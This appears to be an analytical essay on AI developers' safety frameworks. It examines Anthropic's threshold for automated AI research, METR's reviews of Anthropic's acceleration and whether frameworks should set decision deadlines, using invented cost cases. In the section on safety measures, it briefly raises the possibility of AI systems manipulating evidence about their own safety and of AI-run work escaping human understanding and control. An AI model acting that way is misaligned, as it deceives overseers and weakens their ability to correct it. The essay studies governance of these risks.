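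OpenAI thus designated its first Critical model under a framework it had already said was inadequate. It had good reason to go ahead, because waiting for the new version could have delayed the designation by months. But its most important new rules remained outside the framework. eWeek thought the bigger test was whether OpenAI would make these emergency safeguards permanent in the next version.

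OpenAI has since said that it has "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns", but it has not added them to version 2. On 28 September, the company called for structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing such training runs. This condition would have covered its own restart a month earlier.

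## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical because of what that one model could do. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also depend on how fast its models improve from one generation to the next. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold, based on the progress it expected. Outsiders have no single test result from which to count the days.

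### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

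Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- *Replacement:* its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- *Acceleration:* AI progress has sped up dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's definition of acceleration has three conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in its models' overall capabilities. It compares that rate with the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

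Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. A company progressing at double the rate would gain about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

To double the overall rate, Anthropic would have to fit three years of algorithmic progress into one if computing power still grew only threefold. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of threefold gains (3 × 3 × 3).

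Anthropic also warns against confusing the rate of progress with researchers' productivity. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that staff in informal October polls thought, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's progress at about twice the old rate. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the idea may turn out to be wrong.

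### How the definition changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic described this threshold as increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold, which then referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In the current version, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

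Readers complained that the February wording could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that the company meant faster progress. That version compared progress only with the rate expected without significant help from AI, and the trend only had to be one that "could lead to" further acceleration.

On 8 July Anthropic added the comparison with its fastest earlier progress and changed "could lead to" to "seems likely to lead to". Both changes make the threshold harder to meet.

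Suppose Larkfield's best sustained progress was ninefold a year. Good ideas have since become scarcer, and its progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Larkfield would pass the April comparison because it is making two years of threefold progress in one, but it would fail the July comparison because doubling its fastest earlier rate would require an 81-fold gain in a year.

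Anthropic explained that progress in such a case might well stay steady, and that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. This reason is coherent, but Larkfield would already depend on AI for half its progress, and its managers would get no warning of that from the threshold.

The revision took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold. The revision may not have affected that conclusion, since Anthropic's estimate was also slightly too low to meet the threshold under the comparison it had used in April. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He objected more generally that companies change their rules too easily, especially in response to a pending event.

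### The August estimate

Anthropic had a weak record on this question. For the February Risk Report, it surveyed staff about their use of its models. METR (2026) criticised the survey for its small sample, for how it framed the questions and for counting one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

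METR recommended reporting evidence that would give earlier warning, and Anthropic discussed leading indicators in August. These pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (report quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace until 15 July.

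The private version of the report was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, it gave Anthropic's central estimate as a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would turn the ninefold yearly gain into about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but a reader of the public report could have taken it to mean 1.3. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right.

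Replacement looked much further off than acceleration, so the determination was always likely to depend on the latter. Mowshowitz notes that on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent.

### METR's reviews of 5 November

Outsiders had not tested the threshold directly before the autumn. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but it did not try to verify whether the company complied with any threshold in its policies.

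METR had already begun a larger investigation, with access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators worked from records and did not try the unreleased models.

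The shorter of METR's two documents, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the models of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. This is consistent with METR's statement, because a crossing could be plausible but still less likely than not.

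The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later period. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower because it concerned well-specified tasks. The team also would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

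The public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

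A doubling on METR's measure would not necessarily meet Anthropic's definition, because the policy requires a comparison with the company's fastest earlier period. Anthropic made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would have added 0.8, and the rate without AI would be 1.2. The actual rate would then be only about 1.7 times that. Someone could therefore accept METR's main estimate and still think the threshold had not been met, although this calculation is rough and depends on AI having contributed little before October 2025.

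Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues did the investigation, read the evidence differently. She wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than it would have liked.

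Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Brinsa identifies McCandlish as the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he appears to have returned to the post he handed to Jared Kaplan in 2024.

There is some reason for secrecy here, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to catch. But that is not a reason to keep a government from seeing the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence.

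### Was this the external review in the policy?

METR examined the section as part of its wider investigation. This was probably not the full external review that Anthropic describes in its policy. That full review was not required in August because Anthropic had not concluded that any model crossed this threshold.

The terms also differed from those in the policy, because Anthropic itself could redact any non-public information from METR's finished text.

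Anthropic's 30-day period for reviewers' comments therefore did not strictly apply, but it is still a useful comparison. METR published 83 days after the Risk Report came out and 85 days after its access began. The 30 days would run from the day METR received the private report, so METR would have finished in time only if it received the report on or after 6 October, nearly eight weeks into its investigation.

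Jurkovic and colleagues took 67 days to do their lighter review, using only the internal report. An investigation with interviews and internal data could reasonably take longer. Doing the same work in 30 days would be difficult, and finishing it before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report would be even harder.

### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic disclosed its determination in its filings for a planned public sale of shares. Companies describe the main risks to investors in such filings. Zinner compared the three versions that Anthropic submitted.

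| Date in 2026 | Event | What it adds about the threshold | Days since 15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the August Risk Report | Anthropic later puts the acceleration at this date below a factor of 2 | 0 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | The public learns of that estimate | 30 |
| 26 October | Original filing | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards | 103 |
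| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its reviews | A crossing by 15 July is plausible | 113 |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic does not consider that this model has met the threshold | 117 |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold on expectation | 118 |

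The last two entries seem to conflict because they cover different questions. In the system card, Anthropic assessed only Mythos 5.2. It found that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, but called its overall assessment uncertain. In the filing a day later, Anthropic based its determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

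Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November.

Even so, the filing informed the public earlier than the policy required, because the next Risk Report was not due until 14 February 2027, 96 days after the filing.

### Why 118 days is not a measured delay

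The 118 days from 15 July to 10 November are not a measure of how long Anthropic took to recognise that it had crossed the threshold, because neither date marks the event needed to measure that. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the time horizons of the best models would have slightly more than doubled in that period.

Anthropic chose 15 July as the cut-off for a report. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, but it did not identify a day, and most of the researchers doubted that the crossing had happened by that date. Anthropic disclosed its determination on 10 November. Its statement on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold suggests that it made the determination in the following eight days, though it may have been close to a decision for longer.

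The grounds also changed. METR asked whether the acceleration had already occurred by July, while Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from future models. The forecasts behind that determination may not have existed in the summer, in which case Anthropic may have decided promptly once it had them.

Still, one can ask why Anthropic did not expect a doubling in August. Its central estimate was already just below two, and a company that believed its progress was still speeding up would presumably have expected to pass two before long. Anthropic could answer that it thought the estimate was too high and did not know whether the trend would continue. The policy does not specify how far ahead the company may look or how confident it must be, so it has considerable freedom over when to make the determination.

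Being able to act on expectations is valuable despite this vagueness, because Anthropic admitted in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. But outsiders cannot check a private forecast. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when.

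### What the determination required

The determination did not require Anthropic to stop anything. It made the company's two promises to delay development relevant, but both promises still depend on strong evidence about competitors. The training delay and waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November went beyond what the policy required.

What Anthropic does plan for this threshold is a set of safety measures. Besides the security research and the logging of AI development described earlier, it intends to:

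- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by studying their internal workings and trying to defeat its own auditing methods
- make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined
- report on its progress in Risk Reports, with review by at least one independent outside party

The logging may be the most urgent of these. Anthropic warned investors that as AI takes over more of its work, the company could lose sight of processes that people might then struggle to understand and control. Comprehensive logs would help staff notice if this happened, although Anthropic plans to use AI to analyse the logs.

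By April, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, however, the company says it doubts that isolated networks will be feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive, though it still plans to complete the first phase of work on them. The roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, and the policy sets no date by which the measures must be in place once the threshold is met.

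Anthropic recommends much more for the whole industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also wants analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated evidence about their own safety.

It is unclear whether the determination requires a full external review of the next Risk Report. The requirement applies to a report covering a model that Anthropic "concludes" has crossed the threshold, and the company made its determination without identifying such a model. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report in February without a full review. Its plan for outside review at this threshold suggests otherwise, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can settle the question by requesting a full review.

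Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still assessing the underlying data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. It gave no date for finishing either task.

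## Whether frameworks should set decision deadlines

OpenAI had no date by which it had to reach a decision about Astra, and Anthropic has none for working out what its own determination implies. A decision deadline would supply one. The case for such a deadline rests on four premises:

1. Capabilities, and people's exposure to them, can grow while a company deliberates.
2. People under commercial pressure tend to postpone costly decisions.
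3. A date lets outsiders see when a company has failed to decide.
4. A company can reach a careful judgement in the time allowed.

The works discussed below are relevant to particular steps of this argument, but none makes it in full. The list of premises, the invented cases and the verdicts are original analysis.

### What grows during a delay

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months supports the first premise for the field as a whole. Amodei (2026) likewise argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

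But a slow decision does not always add danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. *State hazard* comes from using a model of a given ability and accumulates month by month. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model and depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long the advance takes. Pausing development removes step hazard for the length of the pause, but state hazard continues as long as people use the existing models.

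A slow decision adds both hazards if Larkfield keeps using a suspect model and training its successor in the meantime. The first premise therefore holds only for work that the default rule allows to continue.

A deadline also matters less for automated AI research, because the evidence arrives late with or without one. Suppose Larkfield needs 120 days of data to see that its research has sped up, and then takes 32 days to decide what to do. A 21-day deadline for the decision would shorten the total from 152 days to 141, or by about 7 per cent. Those 11 days still have some value, because at five times the 2024 pace, which is OpenAI's lagging indicator for the Critical level, they would contain 55 days of progress at the old rate. But spotting the acceleration a month earlier would save nearly three times as many days.

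### Pressure to postpone

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites sociological research that found managers often resist safety spending that conflicts with profits. The paper suggests that insurers can counter this by raising premiums, which makes a company pay now for a risk it might otherwise ignore. A deadline could have a similar effect, because a manager would have to face a cost in March that could otherwise wait until May. This supports the second premise only indirectly, since the research concerns how much managers spend and not how quickly they decide.

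The premise also has counterexamples. Amodei says that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra within a day. The premise is most plausible where the company may keep using the model while it decides.

However, a deadline does not remove the pressure, and without a default rule it may only force a quick approval. Larkfield's chief executive, for example, might reach the last permitted day with mixed evidence. Stopping the model would cost revenue immediately, while approving it would have no visible downside. If the investigation stayed open, it might still find something, but once the model is approved, everyone can stop looking.

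Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Because the pressure to continue is strong, Westover thinks that even with outside auditors, companies would probably carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". A company that approves its own models seems at least as likely to do this.

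This objection defeats a deadline that stands alone. A default rule that stops use of the model if the date passes without a decision would prevent drift. It would not prevent a hasty approval, so the framework would also need a check on the person who approves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess risks from those who make the decisions. Most of the twelve companies they studied had documented no equivalent.

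### What a date shows outsiders

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, whose framework has since changed a great deal. The researchers also found, more generally, that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, and this still applies.

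A deadline in days is easier to check than "promptly" and could be easier to enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. Missing a deadline would be a fairly clear violation, which also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep deadlines out of its framework.

A deadline helps outsiders only if they know when the period began. If it begins when the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold, the company has a reason to delay that determination. GovAI's assessment of Anthropic's version 3.0, written by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, says that Anthropic already had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold under the old policy, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic gave this as one justification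 for the rewrite. A deadline counted from the determination would strengthen the same incentive.

Counting the deadline from the finding is better, because computer logs record when a test finished. A company could still postpone the test or call its result preliminary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that companies often rely on proprietary internal tests, so third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. It proposes the same minimum thresholds for every company, which outsiders could evaluate. If a deadline ran from the crossing of one of these thresholds, outsiders could check its start date.

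The policy of Magic, a developer of coding models, requires its tests for dangerous capabilities to be ready before its models exceed certain benchmark scores, according to the text quoted in METR's comparison. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic halts further development until they are.

Companies might also set deadlines and then ignore them. Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive because the new reports and safety goals made the company more transparent. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. On balance, they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. *Safety Features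 for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that competitive pressure would probably undermine even perfectly specified commitments.

This is a real risk, but it is smaller for a deadline than for a promise to pause. A company can go years without having to show whether it would pause. A deadline comes due within weeks of each finding, and meeting it is far easier than stopping training. Someone outside the company still has to see the dates of both the finding and the decision. GovAI warns in its assessment that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and a deadline that only the company could check would have the same weakness.

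### Time for a careful judgement

The fourth premise is the weakest. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 75 per cent for governance but only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A deadline is a governance practice and easy to write down, but making a good decision by the deadline depends on the risk analysis.

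Rushed evaluations can be worse than late ones, which is why Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing interval. The time needed also varies. An ordinary METR evaluation takes one to two weeks, OpenAI took up to 26 days to decide on Astra's designation, and METR needed nearly three months to investigate acceleration at Anthropic. A 21-day limit would be more than enough for the first, tight for the second and far too short for the third.

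Gan models a related conflict, in which a regulator promises that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise limits development time rather than decision time, but it raises the same difficulty.

In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all of its computing power to safety. Development may last at most 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the limit on delay. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements,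 so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off between limiting risk and limiting delay.

A company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It cannot guarantee both a decision in 21 days and a given level of confidence unless it knows how fast its tests will produce evidence.

The best way around this is to set a deadline only for interim measures. Larkfield may be unable to find out within 21 days what its model can do, but it can decide who may use the model in the meantime. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as quoted by METR, included suitable options for a model whose required safeguards were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, using a weaker model for one subject or making the monitors more sensitive. If such measures were not enough, Anthropic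 would withdraw the model until the full safeguards were in place. A deadline of this kind makes the fourth premise believable, because nobody has to rush the evaluation.

### Four designs after the same alarm

Companies often have to act before they know whether a warning is correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that the models had crossed a threshold.

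In a new invented case, Larkfield has a model ready for use on 1 June. Test results that day suggest that the model could run cyberattacks against well-defended companies. Staff need 49 days, until 20 July, to find out whether this is true. If the alarm is false, because the test tasks had leaked into the training data, Larkfield can use the model freely from then on. If it is true, the model must stay out of use until new filters are ready on 10 August.

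The table compares four possible rules for Larkfield. For each rule, it shows the number of days, up to 20 July, of lost use if the alarm is false and of unprotected use if it is true.

| Design | What happens | False alarm: days of use lost | True alarm: days of unprotected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision deadline of 21 days | The model is in use until the chief executive decides on 22 June | 0 if the chief executive approves it, 28 if not | 49 if the chief executive approves it, 21 if not |
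| Stop until approval | The model stays out of use from 1 June until staff have the answer | 49 | 0 |
| Minimum wait of 30 days | The model stays out of use until 1 July | 30 | 19 |
| One officer can stop use at once, with a review 14 days later | The officer stops use on 2 June, and a panel reviews this on 16 June | 14 if the panel lifts the stop, 48 if not | 35 if the panel lifts the stop, 1 if not |

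The *fixed deadline* gives the least predictable protection. On 22 June the chief executive does not know which kind of alarm this is, and so must make the same choice in either case. A cautious chief executive limits the unprotected use to 21 days, while an optimistic one allows all 49.

A *stop until approval* gives the most protection against a real danger but is the most disruptive option if the alarm is false. Several companies already promise something close to this. In METR's comparison, eight of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting development. Microsoft would pause development and deployment until its safeguards were adequate for the risk. Meta would pause development even while it investigated whether a catastrophe was possible.

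Westover has several objections to this approach. The stop may come too late. It may also last too long, which would delay the model's benefits and could let an adversary get ahead. Because nobody knows in advance when the stop will come, governments may have too little time to coordinate around it. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might behave badly. Each false alarm would probably make that last problem worse, because staff who had just lost 49 days to leaked test tasks might be slower to run the next test.

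The *minimum wait* delays use by 30 days even if staff explain the false alarm in the first week. After a true alarm, the wait ends 19 days too early, and the rule doesn't require anyone to check the evidence before use begins. Larkfield could extend the wait, but that would turn it into a stop until approval.

*Authority for one officer* is almost as fast as an automatic stop, and the review limits the harm from a mistake, but it depends heavily on the officer. If the officer hesitates, the model stays in use for all 49 days, as it would with no rule. An officer who has stopped a profitable model over a false alarm may well hesitate the next time, so the framework would have to protect the officer from dismissal for an honest mistake. Few companies had anyone suitable when Stelling and colleagues looked. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and the researchers could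 not tell whether that officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them.

How cautious the rule should be depends on how often alarms are true. Suppose that after a true alarm, each day of unprotected use carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident costing $100 billion, so the expected damage is $10 million a day. If keeping the model out of use costs Larkfield $1 million a day, stopping saves a net $9 million a day after a true alarm and wastes $1 million a day after a false one. Stopping is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true.

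Larkfield's own calculation would be different if it had to pay for only $10 billion of the damage. Its expected loss would then be $1 million a day, the same as the cost of stopping, so it would have no financial reason to stop even if it were certain that the alarm was true. The figures are invented, but the gap between the two calculations is a good reason not to leave the approval entirely to people responsible for revenue.

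### Combining them

The designs work better together. Larkfield could let its officer restrict a model at once, require a review within 14 days of the finding, and keep the restriction in place if the review were late or inconclusive. A late review would then cost the company money without reducing safety. If the officer could choose filters or a smaller group of users instead of a complete stop, a false alarm would be less disruptive than the 48 days in the table.

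The reviewers should not report to the chief executive. GovAI's assessment suggests that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, and describes this as a relatively easy way to increase accountability. A board that meets four times a year could not keep to a 14-day limit, so it would have to delegate the review to a few members who could meet at short notice.

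Anthropic's six-week training delay already combines a minimum stop with a review, because the company can extend the delay in January. But Anthropic judges its own progress, and Amodei has not said what progress would be satisfactory.

The combined rule takes effect only after an alarm, and gradual acceleration of AI research may never produce a clear one. A waiting period works better against that danger because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. The main dispute is over how long it should be. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14 days wholly inadequate and would rather stop the race altogether. Westover proposes, as one possible stopgap, barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. At METR's doubling time, the best models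 available to researchers would then have time horizons about a third as long as those of the newest models.
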